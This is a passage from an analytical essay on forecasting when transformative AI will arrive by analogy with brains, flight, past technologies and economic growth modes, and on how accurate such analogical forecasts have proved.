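Engine power was not enough either. Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, had an engine that produced roughly 410 watts per kilogram, almost four times as much as the Wrights'. His aircraft fell into the Potomac River in October 1903 and again in December, nine days before the Wrights succeeded. The Wrights had spent years learning to control gliders. Kokotajlo thinks insight and experiment determined who flew first but not the decade when someone did, and this seems about right, since Alberto Santos-Dumont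 flew in Paris in 1906. Still, the decade wasn't obvious to the people doing the work. In 1901 Wilbur Wright, discouraged by his gliders, told his brother that people would not fly for fifty years.

Kokotajlo himself calls flight weak evidence about AI. He wanted someone to study other attempts to build what nature had already produced, to see whether flight was typical. It may not be, since people trying to design synthetic bacteria have no single quantity like engine power that they can keep increasing until the design problem becomes easy. AI researchers did seem to have such a quantity in computation.

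### From a brain to a date

The roboticist Hans Moravec made an early forecast of this kind in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He estimated from the workings of the retina that a brain performs about 10¹³ (ten trillion) arithmetic operations a second. He expected supercomputers to reach that speed by about 2010 and human-level AI to arrive with them. Supercomputers did reach that speed by 2010, but human-level AI had not arrived by then.

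Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, made a much more elaborate forecast for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI safety. "TAI" is transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Epoch AI explains in a summary that Cotra treats computation as the main bottleneck, which turns a vague question about intelligence into one about something measurable. Her method has six steps:

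1. Estimate how much computation a human brain does. Her central figure is 10¹⁵ operations a second.
2. Allow for human designs being clumsier than the brain. She assumes that a transformative model would need ten times as much, or 10¹⁶.
3. Work out how large a neural network of that kind would be. She gets about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, the adjustable numbers in which a network stores what it has learned. A brain has slightly more synapses than that.
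4. Convert the size of the network into the computation needed to train it.
5. Project how much computation a developer could afford each year, given the price of chips, willingness to spend and improvements in algorithms.
6. Read off the year in which the affordable amount reaches the required amount.

The fourth step uses a formula:

training computation = *F* × *H* × *N*

*F* is the computation the model does for each second of its experience. *H* is the horizon, or how long the model has to act before it gets useful feedback. This could be a second for predicting the next word of a text, or years for running a business. *N* is the number of trials of length *H* the model needs, which grows with its number of parameters. Cotra's central estimates for training range from about 10³¹ operations with a short horizon to about 10³⁸ with a long one. She described the horizon as her biggest source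 of uncertainty.

She then combined these estimates with others based on the computation in one human lifetime, the amount of information in the genome, and the computation done by all animal brains during evolution. Scott Alexander's 2022 essay *Biological Anchors* reports that the combined estimate gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

### A worked example

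A simplified version uses a constant rate of growth and a single, arbitrary horizon of 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes. The other inputs are rounded from Cotra's report and Alexander's later review of it. Cotra's low estimate of 10³¹ operations implies about 10¹⁵ trials if each lasts one second.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| *F*, operations per second of experience | 10¹⁶ |
| *H*, seconds before feedback | 10³ |
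| *N*, number of trials | 10¹⁵ |
| Training computation needed, *F* × *H* × *N* | 10³⁴ |
| Computation used to train GPT-3, the leading model of 2020 | 10²³ |
| Increase needed | 10¹¹ times |
| Growth in computation, adjusted for better algorithms | 3.6 times a year |
| Years needed, log(10¹¹) ÷ log(3.6) | 19.8 |
| **Date** | **about 2040** |

If the horizon is ten times longer, at nearly three hours, the model needs 10³⁵ operations. That much computation becomes affordable after 21.6 years, so the date moves to about 2042. A tenfold error in the horizon moves the date by less than two years because affordable computation grows tenfold in that time. An error in the estimate of the brain's computation would matter somewhat more, since a bigger model also needs more trials.

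An error moves the forecast date further when growth is slow. Cotra expected spending to level off once the largest training run cost about 1% of a leading economy's annual output. If growth fell to 1.7 times a year, a tenfold error would move the date by a little over four years. This slowdown and the weight she gave to longer horizons help explain why her median was 2052 rather than 2040.

The rate of growth affects the forecast far more than any single tenfold error. At 10.7 times a year instead of 3.6, the original gap closes in 10.7 years, in about 2031. Studying how fast algorithms were improving would have improved the forecast more than another year of neuroscience.

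### Twenty watts

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), Yudkowsky rejected using the brain's computation to predict when AGI will arrive. Nobody would predict that AGI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, roughly the power a human brain uses, because neurons and chips use energy too differently for the comparison to help. Yudkowsky thinks they use computation just as differently, and that comparing their computation sounds more reasonable only because people know less about how brains compute.

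In his view, the date of AGI depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power they would need at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can graph only the first. Moravec predicted the available hardware and mistakenly assumed that the rest would follow.

Yudkowsky also tested the method against the past. Cotra assumed that better algorithms halve the required computation every two to three years. Yudkowsky took this to mean that programmers using the methods of 2006 could have matched AlphaGo, the program that beat a Go champion in 2016, with 8 to 16 times as much computing power. He thought this was plainly false. In 2006 nobody could reliably train networks with many layers, and making them wider didn't help much, so extra computing power would have been largely wasted. New knowledge can make new methods possible, as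 well as reduce the computation that old ones need.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped run Open Philanthropy at the time, answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*. He said he would take a forecast based on watts seriously if AI improved steadily as it used more power, and if machines had begun to match insects at about the power that insects use. He thought something like this was true of computation. This is the right kind of answer because it rests on a relation between resource and ability that might hold for both brains and machines. The evidence that larger networks perform better was already strong in 2021. The comparison with insects was much less precise, because it is hard to say when a machine is as capable as a bee.

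Karnofsky also thought that Yudkowsky had misunderstood the purpose of Cotra's forecast. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky agreed that developers will almost certainly not build transformative AI in the way Cotra costed. But he argued that once they can afford one expensive route, they will probably take either that route or a cheaper one, so her dates work as a rough upper limit on how long it will take. He gave transformative AI at least a 10% chance of arriving by 2036, 50% by 2060 and two in three by 2100.

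The remaining disagreement is about whether the expensive route would work. Yudkowsky suspected that it would not. If someone scaled GPT-3's design up to the size of a brain, he expected its performance to level off at about whatever GPT-4 turned out to be able to do. A commenter on Karnofsky's reply raised the separate concern that developers might run short of suitable training data and tasks before they ran short of computation. Karnofsky accepted that this could cause a long delay.

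### How the forecasts have aged

In 2022 Cotra brought her median forecast forward to 2040. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, adapted her model the same year and got 2036. In 2023 Tom Davidson published a version in which AI speeds up its own development, with a median of 2043. Alexander reviews this history in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), using a 2025 assessment by John Crox. Crox found that computation, adjusted for better algorithms, had been growing by a factor of 10.7 a year. Cotra and Davidson had expected a factor of 3.6. With the measured figures, Davidson's model gave 2030.

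Cotra was close on spending and on the price of chips. Her largest error was expecting algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, when they improved by about 200%. She had relied mainly on a study of six image-recognition models from 2012 to 2019, in which the computation needed for a fixed result halved every 16 months, an improvement of about 68% a year. She assumed a slower rate for transformative AI because researchers could not yet aim at it directly, as they can with a narrow test. Later research found that algorithms improve faster on hard tasks at the frontier than on easy ones such as that image test.

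Cotra had written that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model. The blogger Nostalgebraist noticed this and warned that a forecast that looks complicated could depend on one or two guesses. In the worked example, correcting only the rate of algorithmic progress raises growth from a factor of 3.6 a year to about 8.3 and moves the date from 2040 to 2032.

Yudkowsky's record is mixed. His guess that progress would level off looks wrong, because AI models have gone well beyond GPT-4. However, developers have also changed their training methods, and nobody ran the exact experiment he described. Alexander finds that no new paradigm of the sort he expected has appeared. But Yudkowsky also said that 2050 was too late because researchers would keep finding cheaper methods, and they did. Cotra's biggest error was in estimating the growth of knowledge, which Yudkowsky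 had said nobody knew how to graph.

Alexander is impressed that correcting two of Cotra's inputs gives a date close to the one many forecasters now expect. That is a real achievement, but agreement with current opinion is a weak test. Developments since 2020 have tested how fast computation grows and whether AI improves with it, but not yet whether a machine needs about as much computation as a brain.

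### A probability of 0.4%

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023), an entry in an Open Philanthropy essay contest, also started from the brain but gave a much more pessimistic forecast. Ted Sanders was working at OpenAI at the time, and both he and Allyn-Feuer thought AGI was likely eventually. They broke its arrival by 2043 into ten steps and gave each one a probability, assuming the earlier steps had succeeded.

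| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% |
| AI learns new tasks faster than people do | 40% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour for the work of one person | 16% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Industry makes enough chips and electricity | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% |
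| War does not derail progress | 70% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% |
| Economic depression does not derail progress | 95% |
| **All ten** | **0.4%** |

The brain matters most in the third step. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated that it performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second, at least 100,000 times Cotra's figure. They also thought that computers were about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than brains and would improve no more than a hundredfold in fifteen years. They gave an 80% chance that AGI would need between one ten-thousandth and ten thousand times the brain's computation.

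The final figure depends on more than the brain comparison. Raising the third step from 16% to 80% lifts the total only to 2%, and setting each of the first three steps to 90% lifts it to about 8%. The authors admit that multiplying ten probabilities almost guarantees a low answer, but argue that they properly accounted for the links between steps. They also forecast something more demanding than AGI in the usual sense. Their version has to do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, for no more than a human would cost, and companies have to be using it on a large scale.

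It is too early to judge the whole forecast, which runs to 2043, but its estimates for software and running costs already look too pessimistic. A single leading AI chip performs very roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a few dozen of them can serve many users at once. Models running on such hardware write programs and prove theorems, so a good deal of intellectual work evidently does not require 10²⁰ operations a second for each worker. This is much weaker evidence about robots, and it has almost no bearing on the chance of a war over Taiwan, one of the main risks in the forecast.

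### What a natural yardstick leaves open

Birds prove that heavier-than-air flight is physically possible, and brains prove the same about general intelligence, so the laws of physics don't forbid either. Brains also show that general intelligence doesn't require extraordinary amounts of energy or material. They don't prove that a digital computer can achieve it, and people such as Jaeger still dispute that one can.

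A living thing can also suggest an amount of a resource that will be enough, but not the minimum. Kokotajlo estimates that human muscle at its best has about a tenth of the power of bird muscle for its weight. Yet in 1979 the cyclist Bryan Allen pedalled an aircraft, the *Gossamer Albatross*, across the English Channel. Its designer, Paul MacCready, had lighter materials than the Wrights and 76 more years of aerodynamics to draw on, so he needed far less power. Langley's aircraft had much more power than a bird and still crashed. How much of a resource is enough depends on what the builders know, which can't be learned from the animal.

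The figures for the brain are also too uncertain to give a date. Moravec's estimate and the highest one from Allyn-Feuer and Sanders differ by a factor of 100 million. Even a precise figure would not show which design will work. Steven Byrnes, in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), takes the brain as evidence that a fairly simple learning algorithm has yet to be discovered. He guesses that with this algorithm, a single gaming graphics card would be enough to train a human-level AGI, and he puts its arrival "probably 5–25 years" away. He also expects that language models will never reach that level, however much computation they use.

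Cotra started from the same brain and estimated a training run too large for any existing computer. Further measurements of the brain are unlikely to settle which estimate is closer. A more useful test, proposed by Byrnes, is whether AI systems can start a company and build it to a billion dollars a year in revenue with no human help. If language models can do this, he is wrong about them.

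## How accurate are forecasts made by analogy?

Moravec and Cotra each based a forecast on the human brain, but a single forecast can be right or wrong by luck. Testing the method requires collecting many forecasts made by analogy and comparing their accuracy with that of forecasts made another way. A few researchers have done this for strikes, takeovers and sales of electronic goods, and others have tested related methods in world politics. They generally find that using several past cases helps somewhat and that a single case is a poor guide.

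### The pull of an irrelevant likeness

*Seeing the past in the present* (1981), by the psychologist Thomas Gilovich, reports three experiments on whether a meaningless resemblance can sway a decision. In the first two, 14 sportswriters and 18 college football coaches gave higher ratings to imaginary college players whose descriptions included an irrelevant comparison with a current professional who played the same position.

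In Gilovich's third experiment, 42 political science students recommended how to resolve an invented international crisis. The text they read contained small reminders of either the Second World War or the Vietnam War. For example, refugees fled in boxcars in one version and in small boats in the other. Students who read the Second World War version leaned more towards intervention, although the refugees' means of transport had no bearing on whether intervention would work. The experiment showed that irrelevant details changed the students' advice, but because the crisis was invented, Gilovich could not check that advice against an outcome.

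President Truman made such a comparison in July 1950, when he cited "the fateful lesson of the 1930's" in asking Congress to support a war in Korea. In *When History Seems to Repeat Itself*, Ghilani, Luminet and Klein (2022) tested whether such lessons change what people expect to happen in real disputes. In their first two experiments, some participants read that harsh treatment of Germany at Versailles in 1919 had helped cause the Second World War, while others read that appeasement at Munich in 1938 had helped cause it. All participants then read a made-up news article in which the United States was either tough or conciliatory towards Iran over its nuclear programme, and estimated how Iran would behave over the next five years.

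If people reason from such lessons, they should be more pessimistic when American policy matches the one they have just read about. This happened in an experiment with 132 students, mostly Belgian. On a scale from −100 (Iran will certainly seek weapons) to 100 (it will certainly keep to civilian uses), students with a matching lesson averaged about −12 and the others about 0. But in a repeat with 392 British adults, both groups averaged about 14. Across all four experiments, the effect was very small, at 0.08 standard deviations, though it was 0.24 among people who knew relatively little about the dispute. These experiments also measured influence rather than accuracy, but they suggest that historical lessons have more effect on people who are less able to check them.

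The cases that come to mind may also be unusual. In the experiments reported in *The least likely of times* (2005), some people were asked to recall any instance of an event, and others were asked for an atypical one. Both groups recalled equally atypical instances, but only the first group then made extreme forecasts, apparently because they didn't realise how unusual their example was. They were predicting their own feelings rather than historical events, but a forecaster who immediately thinks of the railway or the atomic bomb may be making a similar mistake.

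### Structured analogies

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman once worked with a small team to design a course on decision-making for Israeli high schools. The members thought they would need 18 to 30 months to prepare a proposal for the education ministry. Kahneman then asked a colleague with long experience of such work to think of similar projects. The colleague recalled that about 40% of the teams had given up and that the others had taken at least seven years. Kahneman's team took eight years. The colleague already knew of these cases but had not used them until Kahneman asked.

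Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured analogies for forecasting*, turned this kind of questioning into a procedure. Their 2004 working paper, also called *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*, describes it in five steps:

1. An administrator writes a short, accurate description of the situation and, where possible, lists the ways it could end.
2. The administrator recruits experts who are likely to know of similar situations, preferably at least five.
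3. Each expert describes as many analogous cases as possible, without yet considering how close they are.
4. The expert lists the likenesses and differences, rates each case's similarity from 0 to 10, and matches its outcome to one on the list.
5. The administrator derives a forecast from these answers by a rule chosen beforehand. In the main test, the forecast was the outcome of the case with the highest rating.

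One expert, for instance, compared a hostile bid for a telephone company to three earlier events: a bank takeover (rated 8), a merger of government agencies (4) and a merger of two facilities (3). The bank takeover, which had the highest rating, matched the outcome "the bid succeeds at about the price offered", so that became the forecast.

Green and Armstrong tested the procedure on eight real conflicts, most of them disguised so that experts would not recognise them. The conflicts included a nurses' pay dispute, a sit-in by artists at a gallery, and a quarrel between two countries over a dam. Each had three to six possible outcomes. The figures below are averages across all eight.

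| How the forecast was made | Correct |
|---|---|
| Guessing at random | 28% |
| Experts' unaided judgement | 32% |
| Experts' own judgement after listing analogies | 42% |
| Rule applied to the experts' analogies | 46% |
| Rule, where the expert had only one analogy | 38% |
| Rule, where the expert had two or more | 56% |
| Rule, where the expert had two or more and direct experience of the closest | 60% |

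The rule did better than the experts who supplied the analogies. In the 22 cases where an expert's own forecast contradicted the outcome of their analogies, the experts were right 25% of the time, and the rule would have been right 45% of the time. Specialists with five or more years of experience managing conflicts did slightly worse than those with less.

The test has several weaknesses. Green and Armstrong did not assign experts to the two methods at random. They also counted as unaided the experts who tried to use analogies but couldn't think of any, and these experts made 44 of the 106 unaided forecasts. Experts who can recall two similar disputes may know more about disputes in general, so the method may explain only part of their higher accuracy. The 60% figure comes from 23 forecasts. In the nurses' dispute, unaided forecasts were more accurate, at 73% against 57%. Green and Armstrong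 were also testing a procedure they had invented. Still, forecasts made with the procedure were more accurate in seven of the eight conflicts, which is reasonable evidence that it helps.

### Two older checklists

Before Green and Armstrong, the political scientist Richard Neustadt and the historian Ernest May published a more elaborate method for government officials in *Thinking in Time* (1986). An official first sorts the facts of the present situation into known, unclear and presumed. Whenever someone mentions a past case, the official lists how it resembles the present and how it differs. The official also asks what new information would change the decision.

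One example is the American swine flu scare of 1976. A soldier at Fort Dix in New Jersey died of a virus that resembled the one experts then linked to the pandemic of 1918. But there were important differences. The virus had not been found spreading beyond the army base, and doctors now had antibiotics for the bacterial pneumonia that had killed many people in 1918. The government set out to vaccinate the whole country. The pandemic never came, and the government stopped the programme in December, after more than 40 million vaccinations, because some people had developed a paralysing illness. Russell Alexander, a member of the government's advisory panel, had asked beforehand what evidence would change the panel's mind, but his colleagues did not pursue the question.

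Like Neustadt and May, Green and Armstrong want people to write down differences as well as similarities. But Neustadt and May let the official decide what the comparison implies, while Green and Armstrong use a rule. The results from the eight conflicts suggest that people are somewhat less accurate when they take that step themselves. But an official may need to reject a bad analogy, and a rule that always picks the highest-rated case can't do that.

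In the 1970s, the American forecaster Joseph Martino wrote a checklist for technological analogies, which advised forecasters to compare the old and new cases along nine dimensions: technological, economic, managerial, political, social, cultural, intellectual, religious or ethical, and ecological. For example, a new machine might work as well as an old one and cost no more, but spread more slowly because no organisation knows how to manage it. Martino also warned that people in the later case may act differently because they know how the earlier one turned out. Governments that know about past boiler explosions might start inspecting AI systems sooner than they did steamboats.

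No one seems to have tested either checklist by scoring forecasts made with it. Both are sensible ways to find differences that weaken an analogy, but Martino's gives a forecaster no way to weigh its nine dimensions against one another.

### The railway as a guide to space

*The Railroad and the Space Program*, a 1965 book edited by the historian Bruce Mazlish, is an early systematic attempt to use an industrial technology to think about a new one. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences organised the project with money from NASA, which wanted to know how its work might affect society. Historians and economists wrote about the railway's effects on engineering, business management, politics and the American imagination, and considered what those effects might imply for space travel.

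Mazlish concluded that no single invention determines the course of an economy, that inventions help some places and harm others, and that an invention's effects change as it develops. One contributor, the economist Robert Fogel, had recently estimated that American output in 1890 would have been less than 5% lower without railways, because canals and wagons could have carried much of the freight. His estimate was a useful correction for anyone who wanted to justify spending on space by citing the railways' supposed economic benefits.

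These conclusions have held up fairly well, partly because they are too general to be easily proved wrong. They would not have helped anyone predict that satellite communication, weather forecasting and navigation would become the space programme's main everyday uses. A forecaster who modelled the space programme closely on the railway would have looked for profits from carrying people and goods. The book is more useful as a study of what railways did than as evidence that analogy can forecast the effects of a new technology.

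### Choosing the right older product

Companies often need to forecast sales of a product before anyone has bought it. Many use the Bass model, which divides buyers into those who decide for themselves and those who copy earlier buyers:

new buyers this year = *p* × (*m* − *Y*) + *q* × (*Y* ÷ *m*) × (*m* − *Y*)

Here *m* is the number of people who will ever buy the product, and *Y* is the number who have already done so. The rate of independent buying is *p*, and the strength of imitation is *q*. If *m* is 1,000,000, *p* is 0.02 and *q* is 0.4, then 20,000 people buy in the first year. In the second, 980,000 potential buyers remain, of whom 19,600 buy independently and 7,840 copy others, for a total of 27,440. Sales keep rising until the product starts to run out of new customers.

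A product that is not yet on sale has no sales figures for estimating *p* and *q*, so forecasters often borrow them from an older product. In one case, managers judged whether satellite television would spread like colour television in the 1960s or cable television in the 1980s. They chose cable, and the forecast looked promising, but there were only five later observations to check it against.

Goodwin, Dyussekeneva and Meeran (2013) ran a much larger test in *The use of analogies in forecasting the annual sales of new electronics products*. They used 23 products on sale in the United States before 1995, such as video recorders and fax machines, to forecast sales of 21 later ones, including digital cameras and smartphones. They measured each forecast's average error as a percentage of the new product's average yearly sales.

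| Where *p* and *q* came from | Average error |
|---|---|
| One older product, chosen at random | 69% |
| The most similar older product | 65% |
| The three most similar | 59% |
| The five most similar | 53% |
| All 23 older products | 53% |
| The best single older product, chosen with hindsight | 30% |
| The new product's own sales, known only afterwards | 14% |

The researchers judged similarity on 13 features, such as whether a product was portable and how many days a person on an average income would have to work to buy it. The most similar product did not give significantly better forecasts than one picked at random. The table shows that a fairly good match usually existed, since the best older product would have cut the average error to 30%, but it was hard to recognise beforehand. Anyone who argues that steam is the right model for AI has the same difficulty and fewer cases to choose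 from.

Using several products helped because their peculiarities tended to cancel out. Most of the improvement came from the first five or six, even when the researchers picked them at random. In Green and Armstrong's study of conflicts, forecasts that pooled all the experts' analogies were right 39% to 40% of the time, compared with 46% for forecasts based on each expert's highest-rated case. The two results are not directly comparable, because the product forecasts averaged numbers while the conflict forecasts chose among outcomes. Still, they suggest that thinking of several cases is useful and that the best way to combine them depends on the problem.

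Even the 53% error understates how inaccurate a forecast made at launch would be, because Goodwin and colleagues estimated the size of each market from sales that nobody could have known then. They also left out older products with fewer than five years of sales, which removed some failures. The imitation figure, *q*, was nearly 0.5 higher for the later products, perhaps because the internet spread word of them faster or because prices fell more quickly. Averaging more old products could not correct for this change, because it affected nearly all the new ones.

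The researchers also looked at published figures for 54 products that went on sale between 1815 and 1991. These fell into five groups, including farm equipment, medical equipment and electrical appliances. After allowing for launch date, market size and the length of the sales record, they found no significant difference between the groups in *p* or *q*, so knowing a technology's broad category was little help in predicting how it would spread.

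### Comparison classes in forecasting tournaments

Forecasting tournaments usually ask for probabilities, which need a different kind of score. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the probabilities that a forecaster gave and what happened, counting 1 for the outcome that occurred and 0 for the one that did not. For a yes-or-no question it runs from 0, which is perfect, to 2. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015) uses the example of an event that a forecaster thinks is 75% likely and that then happens, which is the first line here:

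The event happens: (1 − 0.75)² + (0 − 0.25)² = 0.125

The event does not happen: (0 − 0.75)² + (1 − 0.25)² = 1.125

A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.5. Forecasters get the best score on average by reporting the probabilities they believe.

In *Developing expert political judgment*, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) used this score to test a training course in four tournaments between 2011 and 2015. American intelligence agencies supplied 100 to 150 questions a year, such as whether Russia would test a long-range missile by a certain date. The researchers randomly assigned volunteers to receive training or not. The course took less than an hour and covered base rates, reference classes, averaging, and common biases. Before considering the latest news, a trained forecaster would be encouraged to ask how often Russia had tested such missiles.

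Trained forecasters scored better than untrained ones every year, by 10% in the first year, 12% in the second, 6% in the third and 7% in the fourth. A 10% improvement would lower a score from 0.40 to 0.36, which is about the same as giving a 58% chance instead of 55% to something that then happens. That is a small gain on a single question, but worthwhile for an hour's training if it lasts for a year.

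The evidence that comparison classes produced the gain is weaker. In the final year, trained forecasters could tick boxes to show which principles they had used, and those who ticked "comparison classes" tended to be more accurate. But forecasters chose which principles to use, so better forecasters may simply have used that one more. Those who reported reviewing past mistakes tended to score worse, probably because people review forecasts that have gone wrong. In the first year, Chang and colleagues also gave 113 people a different course on questioning assumptions and imagining best and worst cases, without the lessons on comparison classes. Their scores improved by 11%, as much as the scores of people who had learned about base rates.

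Random assignment makes this stronger evidence than the study of eight conflicts. It supports the outside view as one of a good forecaster's habits, but it doesn't show that looking up a base rate is enough.

### Marking old predictions about technology

These studies cover short periods, but many people want to forecast technology decades ahead. One way to test long-range forecasts is to compare old ones with what happened. *Modeling Progress in AI* (Brundage, 2015) cites a 2012 review by Carie Mullins, which found that short-term technology forecasts were generally more accurate than long-term ones, and quantitative forecasts more accurate than qualitative ones.

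In a further analysis published in 2013, Shannon Fye, Mullins and two colleagues tested nine features of a forecast and found that only the method and how far ahead the forecast was made had a significant effect on accuracy. Quantitative methods, such as extending a trend, were best at predicting when something would happen. Expert forecasts had the highest share of predicted events that eventually happened, whether or not the date was right. Forecasts were about as likely to be too late as too early, contrary to the common belief that people always expect technology too soon.

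Neither result is a direct test of analogy. An analogy can be qualitative, such as a loose comparison between AI and the railway, or quantitative, such as using the railway's yearly mileage to estimate how fast a network grows. The evidence favours quantitative analogies, since they produce a number and a date that others can check.

Later reviewers disagree about how good the record is. In 2022 Holden Karnofsky commissioned an assessment of predictions by the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He thought Asimov had done quite well, Heinlein badly and Clarke somewhere in between, and concluded that long-range forecasting was not hopeless. The programmer Dan Luu reviewed a group of well-known futurists the same year and was much harsher. He scored Ray Kurzweil, who is famous for extending exponential trends, at about 7%. In 2010 Kurzweil had rated 86%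 of a different set of his own predictions as entirely or essentially correct.

Differences that large are partly due to how the predictions were graded. For example, a prediction that computers will be "common" in clothing could be graded right or wrong depending on whether a smartwatch counts as clothing. Luu found that the people with better records usually knew a field in detail and thought hard about their past mistakes, while those with worse records tended to apply one big idea to everything. That is plausible, but he studied a small number of people and already knew how their predictions had turned out.

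### How much of this applies to AGI?

The tournament questions had clear answers and ran from a few weeks to several months, according to *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*. Most of the conflicts and products also had many precedents. AGI may be decades away, has never happened and has no agreed definition. Green and Armstrong's experts did best when they had lived through a similar case, and nobody has lived through the arrival of AGI.

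The Brier score is also much less informative for a single event than for many. Suppose one person gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving within twenty years and another gives it 60%. If it doesn't arrive, they score 0.08 and 0.72. If it does, they score 1.28 and 0.32. Either way, one will look much better after twenty years, but a single result can't show who was the better forecaster. A tournament with a hundred questions can allow that comparison within a year.

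Forecasts about AI have succeeded where there was a good measure of progress. In their 1995 textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965, extended the line, and correctly predicted that a program would overtake the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) calls this an exception and says that most earlier attempts to forecast AI had not worked very well. Chess had an accepted rating system and an obvious target. Human-level AI had no such measure in 2020. Researchers have since built broad capability indexes, but they have not agreed on what score would count as AGI.

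Evidence on longer-range forecasts is limited. In 2023, Philip Tetlock and three colleagues published a study of forecasts that experts had made in 1988 and 1997 about events up to 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. Some slow-moving events may therefore be predictable decades ahead. But both kinds of event had happened many times before, so forecasters had base rates to start from.

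The closest test so far comes from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, held in 2022. Participants estimated the chance that an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments, gave an average of 2.3%, and specialists gave 8.6%, according to the institute's 2025 assessment. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. Treating the averages as single forecasts gives Brier scores of about 1.91 for the superforecasters and 1.67 for the specialists, where 2 is the worst possible score. This is a striking result from one question among many, so it doesn't show that superforecasters are generally bad at forecasting AI. But the question had a clear answer and a deadline only three years away, so it should have been much easier than forecasting AGI.

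## Which part of history should AI be compared with?

A forecaster who wants a base rate for AI has to decide which past events to count. The nineteenth-century English logician John Venn illustrated this difficulty, now called the reference class problem. Suppose that living in Madeira harms nine out of ten Englishmen but helps nine out of ten people with tuberculosis. Both figures are correct, but a doctor advising an Englishman with tuberculosis would reach opposite conclusions depending on which one he used. The doctor could look for records of English tuberculosis patients who had moved to Madeira, but an AI forecaster has no records of earlier AGIs to consult.

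People have put advanced AI in at least five classes.

| Class | Past cases | What it suggests about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Changes in how fast the economy grows | Foraging, farming, industry | World output could start doubling in weeks |
| General-purpose technologies | Electricity, the internet | Large effects, spread over decades |
| Arrivals of a more intelligent species | Humans | The newcomer may end up in control |
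| New ways of producing complex designs | The origin of life, human invention | Change too great for economic history to be a guide |
| Beliefs that a new world is about to begin | Religious prophecies | Nothing much happens |

The industrial revolution fits in both of the first two rows. It made the whole economy grow much faster, and firms took decades to adopt its machines.

### Growth modes

The economist Robin Hanson built a model around the first of these classes. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998, revised 2000) uses a series of 54 estimates of total world output over two million years. Nobody recorded output for most of that time, so the economic historian Brad De Long had inferred it from population, assuming that most people lived close to subsistence. Hanson replaced De Long's oldest figures with newer ones based partly on genetics.

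Hanson describes this history as a few long periods, or modes, in which output doubled at a steady interval. A faster mode starts as a tiny part of the economy and eventually outgrows the old one. In the simplest version of the model, total output is the sum of the modes. The version he prefers combines an old mode *x* and a new mode *y* like this:

output = (*x*ᵃ + *y*ᵃ)^(1/*a*)

When *a* is 1, this is an ordinary sum. A larger *a* makes the change from one mode to the next more abrupt, and an *a* close to zero makes it very gradual. The best-fitting value was 2.4 for the change from foraging to farming and 0.094 for the change from farming to industry. Hanson suggests the first change was more abrupt because farmers and foragers competed for the same land and labour, whereas farming and industry helped each other.

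He also included the growth of the largest animal brains as a rough forerunner of the economic modes. The last two columns here follow from his doubling times.

| Mode | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous mode | Next doubling time if industry's successor repeats that speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | | |
| Foraging | 224,000 years | 152 times | 2.2 weeks |
| Farming | 909 years | 246 times | 1.3 weeks |
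| Industry | 6.3 years | 144 times | 2.3 weeks |

The last figure, for example, is 6.3 years ÷ 144 = 0.044 years, or 2.3 weeks. An economy that doubled that often would grow more than six-million-fold in a year. Hanson accepted that physical limits might prevent this, but thought a very dramatic change was likely within a century. He mentioned computers replacing most human labour as one possible cause.

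The model is less informative about when this would happen. Foraging doubled world output about nine times, and farming doubled it between seven and eight times. Industry has already produced more doublings than either, so by that count the next mode should have arrived in 1976 or 1996. Counting each mode's growth separately gives a date of 2067 or 2075.

### How much can so few transitions support?

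The ordinary sum fits the same 54 points almost as well, with an average error of 1.8% instead of 1.7%. But it needs four economic modes, with the industrial era split into one mode that doubled the economy every 58 years from 1730 and another that doubled it every 15 years from 1903. Growth then speeds up between modes by a factor of about 4 to about 270, and the next doubling time could be anything from 18 days to four years. Two formulas that fit about equally well can therefore give forecasts as far apart as two weeks and four years.

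Hanson also checked what each version would have predicted from data up to 1900. The ordinary sum predicted that world output would grow 35-fold by 2000, close to the actual 37-fold. His preferred version predicted 22-fold growth and put the full arrival of industry in about 2060, rather than the 2020 he got from the complete data. Its estimate of industry's doubling time barely changed, at 6.4 years compared with 6.3 from the complete data. But the world economy has grown by roughly 3% to 3.5% a year since 2000, a rate that doubles it in 20 years or more. It has not been speeding up towards a 6.3-year doubling time, as this version implies it should have been.

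Hanson's published estimates also varied. In *Long-Run Growth Trends*, a June 1998 message to a mailing list, he estimated that the doubling time would fall to between one month and four years, starting within about 50 years. An essay from the same month, *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, used a different model and put the change about a century and a half away. The December 2000 version of the main paper gives a doubling time of "days, not years", though its abstract says the evidence only "weakly" suggests this.

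Hanson's history gives good reason not to assume that growth will continue at its present rate. Someone in 1700 who knew that output had doubled about every 900 years, and assumed it would continue to do so, would have been badly wrong about the next three centuries. But three speed-ups, one of which involves animal brains, are too few to estimate the probability of another.

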